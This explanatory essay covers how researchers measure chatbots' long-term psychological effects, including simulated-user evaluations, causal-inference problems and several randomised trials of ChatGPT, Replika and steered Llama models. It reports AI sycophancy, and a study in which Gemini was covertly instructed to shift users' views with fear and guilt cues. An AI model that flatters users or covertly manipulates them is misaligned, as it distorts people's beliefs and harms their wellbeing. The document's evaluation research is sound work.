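# Measuring the long-term psychological effects of AI systems on people: simulated users, human studies and ground truth

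## What is being measured, and what would count as knowing it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. People use them for office work and homework, and also to get advice about a quarrel, to have company and to talk about their distress. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI every day. Researchers want to know whether months of such use change what people believe, how they feel and how they treat each other.

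*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible changes into four kinds: socio-affective (loneliness, emotional dependence), cognitive (the loss of skills that people delegate to AI), epistemic (shifted beliefs, reinforced delusions) and clinical (new or worsened mental illness, addictive use). A single conversation may reveal none of them. For example, a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may only be curious about the topic, but the same ten mentions spread over ten weeks may suggest that the user's mental health is getting worse.

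A longitudinal study, which measures the same people several times over weeks, months or years, can catch such a trend, but it is slow and expensive. *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes pairing it with cheaper evaluations that simulate human impacts in software. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Transluce, an organisation that builds tests of AI behaviour, uses "cognitive security" to mean people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions. In his proposal, large studies of human subjects would establish ground truth, the best available measurement of the real quantity, against which researchers can check a cheaper measurement.

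### Two questions and how their answers combine

In a later comment, Steinhardt explained that his proposal splits the problem into two questions, so software would not have to imitate a person slowly changing over a year. Question A is whether AI behaviour X has psychological effect Y on people, and question B is how often a given AI system shows behaviour X. He would answer A from the existing psychology literature, longitudinal studies and the intuition of domain experts, and B from simulations. He would also use longitudinal studies to check that the two answers combine as expected.

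To answer B for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, researchers instruct a language model to play the user (a simulated user) in many conversations with the system under test (the target model). Another language model, the judge model, scores each conversation against a written rubric. Another essay by Steinhardt, *The Case for Evaluating Model Behaviors* (2026), describes choosing a distribution of situations and averaging the judge's scores across them to get the target model's propensity for the behaviour. The simulated user only has to be lifelike enough, for the length of a conversation, to elicit the behaviour a real user would. It does not have to reproduce psychological changes in the user, such as growing loneliness. Steinhardt's main reasons for simulating users are that evaluators can put different models through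 identical situations and don't need millions of users of their own, though he grants that a good simulator of people is also a guide to influencing them.

Question A concerns the human effect, the change in a person that exposure to the behaviour causes. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a million people a month tell a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. Simulations show that the target model sides uncritically with the user in 20 per cent of such conversations. A trial shows that hearing such a reply, in place of a balanced one, raises the share of people who drop the friend within a month from 10 to 13 per cent, a human effect of 3 percentage points. Then

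1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 6,000

is the expected number of extra lost friendships a month. A rival model with a propensity of 5 per cent would account for 1,500. The appeal of the scheme is easy to see here. Somebody has to run the slow human trial once, and after that a cheap simulation is enough to place each new model.

The multiplication depends on several assumptions. The model must show the behaviour as often in real use as it does in simulation. The flattery in the human trial must match, in kind and strength, the flattery that the judge model counts. The effects of repeated flattery must add up, so that the tenth flattering reply has as much effect as the first. And the people who receive the most of the behaviour must not be the people it affects most.

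A correlation between exposure and susceptibility can change the total without changing either average. In the invented example, one user in ten might be vulnerable, with an effect of 12 points against 2 points for everyone else. The model might side with vulnerable users 65 per cent of the time, perhaps because they plead harder, and with the others 15 per cent of the time. The averages would still be 20 per cent and 3 points, but the expected total would rise from 6,000 to 10,500, with 7,800 of that among the 100,000 vulnerable users. In general, the expected effect per person is the product of the two averages plus the covariance between propensity and effect across users, which an evaluator cannot work out from the averages alone.

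There is already some evidence that propensity measured in tests can differ from propensity in use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that chatbots behaved very differently in the ordinary chat window than through the programming interface that automated tests normally use.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test so far of whether A and B correspond. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on public policy, finance or health, then either read information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of shifting their view in a particular direction. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt.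 For another, they gave it the goal without the cues and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, a judge model found manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of responses from the first version and 8.8 per cent from the second. Both versions changed beliefs and petition-signing more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate made the model more effective on one belief measure each.

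Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict success, which weakens the case for reporting propensity alone as a measure of harm. This is less of a problem for the two-question scheme, because if manipulative cues add nothing to an argument about public policy, the answer to A is roughly zero for that topic, and multiplying it by any propensity still gives roughly zero. But A may need a separate answer for each setting, since outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The same team also found that conversations with simulated participants contained more manipulative cues than conversations with real ones, so B had its own error. All of these findings concern changes within one session, so they provide little evidence about effects over months.

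### Change over time is not an effect

The word "effect" in question A has a strict meaning. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between her outcome with the treatment and her outcome without it, at the same time. In symbols, for person *i*:

effect on *i* = Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0)

Y<sub>i</sub>(1) might be person i's loneliness at the end of a month with a chatbot, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) their loneliness at the end of the same month without one. Each person lives through only one version of the month, so we can observe only one of the two values. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and credits the point to the statisticians Holland and Rubin.

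A randomised trial can estimate a chatbot's average effect on a group of people. Researchers assign people by chance to use the chatbot or go without it, which makes the two groups alike on average. The outcome of the group without the chatbot therefore shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. Because the result is an average, even a flawless trial can't show whether the chatbot harmed a particular person.

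Comparing people with their own past instead can be misleading. The following numbers, again invented, show average loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100 in three randomly assigned groups.

| Group | Start | After a month | Change | Effect (compared with no chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 50 | 44 | −6 | – |
| Plain chatbot | 50 | 44 | −6 | 0 |
| Companion chatbot | 50 | 47 | −3 | +3 |

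Loneliness fell in every group, including the one without a chatbot, so it can fall without a chatbot's help. People often volunteer for a study of loneliness when they feel at their worst, and many would have recovered anyway. The arrival of spring may also have helped, or the weekly questions from the research team may have made participants feel less alone. A company could therefore truthfully announce that users of its companion became 3 points less lonely in a month, even if they would have become 6 points less lonely without it.

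In Akbulut and colleagues' trial of personalised chatbots, 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, one had access to their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but the rate of increase did not differ between versions, so personalisation did not explain it. The researchers attribute the increase to repeated exposure, which is plausible because people need to talk to a chatbot to grow close to it.

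The same explanation is less secure for another of their results. Participants with the unpersonalised and the remembering chatbots became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what five days of thinking about one's relationships and filling in questionnaires would have done alone. The trial does support a narrower causal claim, because that claim rests on a comparison between groups. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than people with the unpersonalised one.

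Even a real difference between groups may not last. In *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) list novelty and placebo effects among the reasons to study people for longer, because early excitement about a tool, or belief in it, can skew people's perceptions before those perceptions settle.

### Three things called ground truth

Researchers who say that a human study will "establish ground truth" may mean any of three things, and a study can succeed at one while failing at the others.

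Most studies of a person's real state, such as whether she is lonely, rely on self-report. The main threat to these measurements is a poor scale, which may measure something other than what its name suggests or may not work well in another culture. Mitchell and colleagues are even more wary of programs that estimate questionnaire scores from a person's messages. They consider such scores weak approximations and point out that a user may have a symptom she never mentions. In the personalisation trial, participants' own ratings of how much they disclosed did not differ between versions of the chatbot, but the number of disclosures counted in their messages grew faster with the version that remembered the user. The researchers had not planned that analysis as a main test, so the result is only suggestive. Still, researchers who want the ground truth about disclosure have to decide whether they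 mean a person's feeling of having confided or the information she has actually given away.

Even a perfect loneliness scale would not show whether a chatbot caused a change in loneliness. The usual obstacle is confounding, where some other cause affects both the exposure and the outcome. For example, a bereavement can make a man lonely and also lead him to use a chatbot at night. Randomisation removes confounding at the start of a trial, but attrition, the loss of participants along the way, can bring it back. If a group of 100 people has an average loneliness score of 50, and the ten loneliest, who average 80, quit because they find the chatbot irritating, the average of those who remain is 46.7, although nobody feels any better. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that trials with attrition, or with participants who do not follow the instructions, can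 face the same problems as studies without randomisation. In the personalisation trial, 9.75 per cent of those who finished the first session did not finish the fifth, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups. This is reassuring, but people in different groups could still have left for different reasons.

Demand effects are changes in participants' answers that arise because they guess what the researcher expects. They can distort both the measurement of a person's state and the estimate of what caused it. The idea goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts that he was struck by how eager participants were to be the "good subject". Comparing groups removes the distortion if everyone in a trial shades their answers equally, but not if people with a warm, chatty companion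 guess that the study is about attachment while people with a plain chatbot guess nothing.

The size of the problem is still disputed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effect sizes from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. It found an average shift towards the hypothesis of 0.21 standard deviations, with wide variation. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested 2,254 experienced participants from Prolific, the recruitment site that the personalisation trial also used. Telling some of them the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. This is encouraging for online trials of chatbots, but none of the three tasks (sharing money, judging a moral dilemma, and an exercise meant to change attitudes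 to a group) involved answering the same questions about one's feelings day after day. The personalisation trial was designed to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations or more, so a shift of 0.21 in one group alone would matter.

A study may also aim to measure how people behave outside it, such as whether a user phones her friends less often when no researcher is asking. The observer effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that somebody is watching, can distort this measurement. Participants in the personalisation trial talked for 15 to 20 minutes a day on a topic the researchers had set, which is not how most people come to confide in a chatbot. Behavioural measures, which record what a person does, come closer to real conduct than self-report. In the manipulation experiments, participants could give up part of their bonus to support a cause, a decision most people would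 take more seriously than ticking a point on a scale. But they still made that decision on a researcher's screen, with a few dollars at stake and a charity the researchers had invented.

### Where the data can come from

Mitchell and colleagues compare three sources of long-term data. None of them reaches all three kinds of ground truth.

Controlled trials are the best source on causes because researchers choose the chatbot's behaviour, assign it at random and ask the same validated questions at fixed intervals. However, these trials are subject to attrition and observer effects, include only people willing to be logged, and mostly last only weeks. Developers also replace models faster than long trials finish. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior* (2026), an essay from Transluce, describes this problem for independent evaluators in general.

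Field studies follow people who use chatbots for their own purposes, through diaries, donated conversations or a company's logs. They come closest to showing how people really behave, and they cover far more kinds of people and topics than any trial. But they have trouble showing what chatbots cause, because lonely people may seek out chatbots and events in the world affect everybody at once. Companies also hold most of the records. Some designs combine features of field studies and trials, such as the experiment that paid randomly chosen Facebook users to stop using the site, which Steinhardt offers as a precedent.

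Simulations are fast and expose nobody to harm, so researchers can use them to explore conversations that no ethics board would let them stage with a vulnerable person. Over long simulations, however, the scenarios become unrealistic and the personalities become stereotypes, and a simulator is unlikely to produce a kind of harm that is absent from its training data. More basically, a simulation contains no person whose loneliness could rise or fall. Researchers can use simulations to measure the propensity in Steinhardt's scheme, provided that the target model treats simulated users as it treats real ones, but they have to study people to measure the human effect.

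## Four weeks with ChatGPT: the MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known attempt to measure how AI affects people over several weeks is a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and produced more than 300,000 messages. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

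Participants agreed to use the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode of interaction and a type of topic. The three modes were typing, talking to a neutral voice, and talking to a more expressive, "engaging" voice. One third of participants could talk about anything, one third received a daily prompt on a non-personal subject, and one third received a daily prompt about their own life. Combining the three modes with the three topic types gave nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers could also pool the topics to compare everyone who typed with everyone who had the engaging voice, about 327 people on each side.

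The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires. They measured loneliness with the eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has statements such as "I lack companionship". The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measured contact with people and includes, for example, a question about how many relatives the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month. An adapted Affective Dependence Scale measured emotional dependence, meaning how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt without it. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale measured compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

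Some of these scales suit a four-week trial better than others. A woman who used to phone her brother every week and now phones him once a month gives the same answer to the Lubben question about relatives, so the scale could miss a real decline in contact. Nobody can rate their dependence on a chatbot they have not yet used, so the researchers took the baselines for dependence and problematic use after week 1. Those baselines include any dependence that developed in the first week.

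### Two versions of the results

The trial has two rather different write-ups. In the March 2025 abstract, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence.

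By October 2025, Fang and colleagues had dropped most of these findings. In the revised abstract, under a title that now refers to *Extended Chatbot Use*, they report that they detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions on how people felt afterwards. Analysis of the messages showed that the conditions did change how both the chatbot and the participants behaved in their conversations.

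The result closest to an effect in the October version is that personal conversation appears to make people slightly less emotionally dependent. The coefficient is −0.09 (standard error 0.044, p = 0.05), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to zero. But there are two comparisons with a reference group for mode and two for topic, each on four outcomes, which makes sixteen tests, not counting combinations. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 56 per cent, so I would not rely on this result.

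The versions differ mainly in how they treat time spent with the chatbot. The March version adjusted for each person's daily minutes of use, so that it compared people who talked for equally long, and the October version dropped the adjustment. Adjusting for usage can bias the comparison because people choose how long to talk after they are assigned voice or text, and the assignment can influence that choice.

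Suppose, with invented numbers, that voice has no effect on loneliness. In a text group of 100, the 20 lonely members talk for fifteen minutes a day and the other 80 talk for five. In a voice group of 100, the 20 lonely members also talk for fifteen minutes, but so do 20 of the others, because they enjoy the voice. Loneliness is equally common in both groups, but among the fifteen-minute users, 100 per cent are lonely in the text group and 50 per cent in the voice group. An analysis that compares people with equal minutes would wrongly suggest that voice reduces loneliness. It is hard to say whether this happened in March, but the possibility is a good reason to prefer the October analysis, which keeps the comparison between the randomised groups.

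One regression in the March analysis also seems to have treated each participant's five weekly rows as five people. It lists 981 participants but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, a number that should be a little smaller than the number of independent observations. Five rows for each of 981 people make 4,905, and nine estimated coefficients would leave exactly 4,896. If each person's rows carry largely the same information, the standard errors are too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. At that maximum, a reported p-value of 0.01 should have been about 0.25. The March paper already included a mixed model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same person, and it showed no effects of condition.

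A null result does not rule out modest effects. With 327 people on each side, a plain comparison of final scores has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores improves on this somewhat, but the trial could easily have missed smaller differences. Participants also averaged little more than five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a chatbot.

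Attrition is a bigger worry, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39 per cent) completed the study, a far smaller share than in the five-day personalisation trial. If those who disliked talking about their private lives left the personal-topic groups, the people who stayed in those groups would no longer be a random third of those who enrolled.

### Why heavier use is not a dose

The October version kept the finding that participants who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, had consistently worse outcomes: more loneliness, less contact with people, more dependence and more problematic use. OpenAI's analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations found a similar pattern among very heavy users. The trial doesn't show that heavier use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

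The researchers randomly assigned each participant a voice and a topic, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. The association between time spent and outcomes is therefore observational, and confounding could produce it even if the chatbot had no effect.

In an invented example, 1,000 participants start the month with a loneliness score of 40 out of 100. Then 200 of them lose a job or a partner, and their scores rise to 60, while the other 800 stay at 40. Heavy use doesn't affect anyone's loneliness, but 60 per cent of the 200 become heavy users, compared with 20 per cent of the 800.

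| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bad month | 80 people, score 60 | 120 people, score 60 |
| Had an ordinary month | 640 people, score 40 | 160 people, score 40 |
| Average score | 42.2 | 48.6 |

Heavy users end the month 6.4 points lonelier than light users. The usual remedy, adjusting for loneliness at the start, would remove none of the gap because everyone started with the same score. Adjusting does help when some people are already lonelier at the start, but a single questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely and can't capture what happens to people in week two.

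The association is even weaker evidence of causation for emotional dependence and problematic use. Someone who feels a need for the chatbot will use it more, more or less by definition, so time spent may be a symptom of dependence rather than its cause. The same caution applies to Fang and colleagues' finding that participants who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it had higher dependence and more problematic use.

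Folk and Dunn found some evidence that loneliness drives use in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad and fairly stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use of social chatbots, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and use each predicted a later increase in the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people felt more isolated four months after their use increased.

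So loneliness probably does lead to chatbot use, and use may also lead to loneliness. Measuring use first rules out later loneliness as its cause, but something else could still cause both, with one appearing before the other. For example, a man whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel the full isolation only in July, after he has moved out.

To separate the two, researchers would have to randomise something that changes how much people use the chatbot. One way is randomised encouragement: everyone may use the chatbot as they like, but a randomly chosen half gets reminders, or a small payment for longer sessions. In the invented example, split the 1,000 participants into two halves, each with 100 people who have a bad month. Suppose encouragement raises the share of heavy users from 28 to 48 per cent. If heavy use does nothing, both halves end with an average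 loneliness of 44, and the false gap of 6.4 points is gone. If heavy use really adds 5 points, the averages are 46.4 and 45.4. The estimate of the effect is then the difference in loneliness divided by the difference in heavy use:

(46.4 − 45.4) / (0.48 − 0.28) = 5

This works only if the encouragement affects loneliness solely through use. A friendly daily reminder might itself make people feel less alone, and we would then wrongly attribute that effect to the chatbot. The estimate also applies to the people whose behaviour the reminder changed, who are unlikely to be the heaviest users, since those people need no reminding. A 5-point effect shows up as a 1-point difference between the halves, so the study needs about 25 times as many people as one that could set each person's use directly.

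Researchers could also limit use, capping a random half of willing heavy users at ten minutes a day and leaving the others alone. This would cover the people there is most concern about. But capped users could switch to another company's chatbot once their time ran out, and results from the first days might reflect annoyance at losing access rather than the benefit of using the chatbot less. The cap would have to last several weeks, and researchers would need to record what people did instead.

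### The missing group without a chatbot

All nine groups in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT, so the trial, like the personalisation trial, cannot compare using a chatbot with not using one. The null result could equally mean that ChatGPT had no effect on loneliness or that it raised or lowered loneliness by the same amount in every group. The trial therefore does not show whether chatbots affect loneliness.

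Researchers who add a group without a chatbot have to decide what its members do instead. If they do nothing, any difference between the groups might come from having a daily task and attention from researchers. If they carry on as usual, many will use a chatbot anyway. Giving them a task of the same length controls for routine and attention, but the result then depends on the task. For example, ten minutes of ChatGPT could look good compared with ten minutes of bad news but poor compared with ten minutes with a friend.

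A two-week trial with first-semester students at a Canadian university shows how much this choice can matter. Lila Metko, in the newsletter BrainPost, describes three groups: one exchanged daily messages with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, one did so with another student, and one kept a journal. Only the students with a human partner became less lonely. The journal group helps show whether Sam was worse than a person or simply no better than writing to oneself. Without the human group, a reader might have concluded that two weeks is too short for anything to help. 404 Media presents the result as a success for texting with a random person, but the human pairs first met face to face, and that meeting may explain part of the benefit.

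### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran a smaller trial that does have a control group. They randomly assigned 183 people to one of two tasks for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. One group exchanged text messages with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. The other played word games on a phone or computer, which involve language and a screen but no social partner. Participants filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 and gave recorded interviews on the first and last days.

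The researchers measured loneliness with the full 20-item UCLA scale and social health with an 18-item scale that includes statements such as "I feel I belong in my community". Replika made no significant difference on either scale compared with the word games. The larger trial lacked this comparison, and the result is mildly reassuring. But with about 90 people in each group, a comparison of final scores has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also recruited and paid the participants, who may have had less to gain or lose than people who go looking for a companion.

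Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on their findings within the Replika group. People who had a stronger desire to connect with others on day 1 (who agreed, for instance, that they wanted someone to talk to right now) were more inclined to anthropomorphise Replika, crediting it with experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had affected their social life more. The researchers infer that the desire to connect leads to anthropomorphism, which in turn determines how much the chatbot changes a person's dealings with other people.

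This is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between a first variable and an outcome passes through a variable in between. In its simplest form, it calculates this indirect effect by multiplying two slopes, *a* × *b*. Here, *a* is how much anthropomorphism rises with each point of desire to connect, and *b* is how much reported impact rises with each point of anthropomorphism among people with the same desire to connect. The result is a causal effect only if nothing else raises both anthropomorphism and reported impact. Randomisation cannot guarantee that here, because it determined who talked to Replika, not how much people wanted to connect or how much they anthropomorphised the chatbot.

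The outcome measure makes the problem worse. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been to their social interactions and to their relationships with family and friends, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The researchers measured impact for the mediation claim as the distance from 4, ignoring direction. Someone who answers 6 (helpful) to both questions gets the same score of 2 as someone who answers 2 (harmful) to both, so a high score doesn't indicate harm. The score also records what participants believe the chatbot did to them rather than observed changes in their social lives. People who favor the ends of a scale will tend both to agree strongly that Replika has feelings and to report a large impact, and that alone could produce a positive *b*.

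The same researchers' earlier work makes me doubt the causal reading further. There, too, people who anthropomorphised a companion chatbot more thought that a relationship with one would have a greater impact on their social life, even if they didn't use companion chatbots themselves. The correlation therefore can't, on its own, show how using a chatbot affects people. It may reflect a general belief that humanlike machines are powerful. The surveys also asked about anthropomorphism and impact at the same time, so the order of events is unclear. A participant who found herself calling her sister more often after talking with Replika might have come to see it as more of a person for that reason.

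The proposed chain remains plausible, and a trial could test it. Researchers could randomise the middle link by giving some people a chatbot that talks about its feelings and others an equally helpful one that does not. They could then count calls and visits to friends instead of asking participants about impact. The UK trials that varied how much an AI seeks a relationship come close to this randomisation. A cheaper test needs only the kind of data that Guingrich and Graziano collected. They measured the desire to connect before participants knew which task they would get, so even among people who scored high on it, assignment to Replika or word games was random. If the chain is right, loneliness and social health should differ more between the two tasks in that subgroup than in everyone else, although with 183 participants only a very large difference would be detectable.

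## Varying how much an AI seeks a relationship: the UK trials

In the Replika trial, participants decided for themselves how humanlike the chatbot was, so the researchers could not tell whether its humanlikeness had any effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, avoided this problem by controlling the chatbot's character and assigning it at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports two of their trials, with 3,534 participants in total. In these trials, a relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things, tells users more about itself over time and takes a personal interest in them, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

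### Steering a model instead of instructing it

People usually give a chatbot a character with a prompt, a written instruction such as "be warm and personal". But a user who finds the chatbot gushing can tell it to act more like a tool, and it will usually comply, so she no longer gets the treatment the researchers assigned her. The trial would lose its treatment mostly among people who disliked the warmth.

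Kirk's team used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, the activations. A steering vector *v* is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ*v*

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, and at λ = +1 it seeks a relationship. Setting λ = −1 subtracts the vector, and the model avoids a relationship. The trials used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the team chose Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download.

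To find *v*, the researchers had three language models write thousands of situations, each with a relationship-seeking reply *r*<sub>+</sub> and a relationship-avoiding reply *r*<sub>−</sub>. Write *L*(*r*) for the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce reply *r* with the vector than without it. Training looks for the *v* that makes the average of

log σ( *d*β [ *L*(*r*<sub>+</sub>) − *L*(*r*<sub>−</sub>) ] )

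as large as possible. Here *d* is +1 or −1 at random and decides whether the training step adds or subtracts the vector, β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its normal behaviour, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When *d* is +1, the formula rewards a vector that favours the warm reply. When *d* is −1, it rewards the same vector, now subtracted, for favouring the cold one. That is why a single list of numbers can push the model in both directions.

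A judge model then compared the vector with prompts that described the same levels in words. Each unit of λ raised Llama's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The equivalent step in a prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. When simulated users asked the prompted models to be less friendly, their scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which cancelled the effect of the prompts. The same request changed Llama's score by less than 0.25 points with the vector at λ = ±1.5.

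This is good evidence for the method, although ±1.5 is stronger steering than any participant in the trials received, and the vector's effect may be less robust at ±0.5. Without the vector, Llama gave way about as easily as the prompted models. Kirk and colleagues therefore leave λ = 0 out of their main comparison, which is between the two relationship-seeking versions ("warm" below) and the two relationship-avoiding ones ("cold").

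People also had to be able to perceive differences in λ. In a calibration study, 297 participants read conversations at different values of λ, held one of their own, and rated the chatbot on scales such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. Between −1 and +1, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the coherence of the replies showed no significant linear trend. The linear rise matters for the later results because, if participants had been unable to tell 0.5 from 1, a levelling-off of attachment between those values would not have been evidence of how people respond to warmth.

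The vector also changes sycophancy. On tests of sycophancy, Llama's average score rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = +1.5. Participants with a warmer chatbot therefore also had a more sycophantic one, and the trials measure the combined effect. Commercial chatbots may well combine the two traits as well, since other researchers have found that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic.

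### Twenty conversations or one

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults agreed to type to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The team recruited them on Prolific to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Besides λ, the team randomised the type of conversation and whether the chatbot had a record of earlier ones. Half the participants chose from emotional and personal topics such as health, career and relationships, while the other half debated British policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for each proposal. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for half the participants and started afresh each day for the rest.

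Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91 per cent) reached the final survey, and the team found no sign that dropout differed between conditions. Dropout is therefore a much smaller concern than in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, with λ, topic and memory randomly assigned in the same way. Five weeks later, after four weeks without the study's chatbot, 1,303 of them (87 per cent) answered another survey. They are the closest these trials come to a group without a chatbot, though they could still use ChatGPT on their own.

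Comparisons between the two trials need care because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The daily users also answered the final questions right after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered them a month after theirs. If the daily users report stronger effects, the reason might be that they had talked to the chatbot twenty times or just that they had talked to it that day.

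### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he has stopped enjoying. Kirk and colleagues asked whether relationship-seeking AI also makes liking and wanting diverge. They measured liking by having participants rate, after every conversation, how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

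The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions in the four-week trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100 except the two health scores.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval, or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
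| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | p < 0.001 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.93 | p < 0.001 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Over those nineteen steps, ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points (0.17 a session) and ratings of the cold versions rose by nearly 4 (0.19 a session). Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the cold chatbot. The rest can fairly be called "declining liking", though the drop was only about 3 points out of 100 over a month.

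This is one of the trial's most useful results, because it compares randomly assigned groups and applies directly to how chatbots are trained. Companies commonly train them on people's preferences in single conversations, and those preferences would overstate how much more engaging people find a warm chatbot after a month.

The evidence that wanting grew over time is weaker. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and by a further 0.61 for each unit of λ (p = 0.045). But the last week drove the rise, and on that Friday "finished this week" meant losing the chatbot for good, rather than having a weekend off as it had before. People might well feel sadder about that even if their attachment had not grown. The average difference of 6 points between warm and cold versions doesn't depend on this trend, so it is better evidence that warmth causes attachment.

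In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a member of the institute's team, puts the finding more strongly, saying that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Participants reported an intention to seek it, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this", and the team did not follow them to see whether they did. Gausen also speaks of self-reinforcing loops of attachment, and in the original abstract Kirk and colleagues warned of possible "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". The evidence for a loop is that participants who felt sadder about parting also intended to seek more AI companionship, but a general fondness for chatbots would produce the same correlation without any loop.

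### More warmth does not mean more attachment

Because λ is a number, the team could draw dose-response curves, as pharmacologists do to show how a drug's effect changes with the amount taken. Most of the curves bend. Engagement, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the wish for future companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. The team tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5, but many outcomes declined at the strongest dose.

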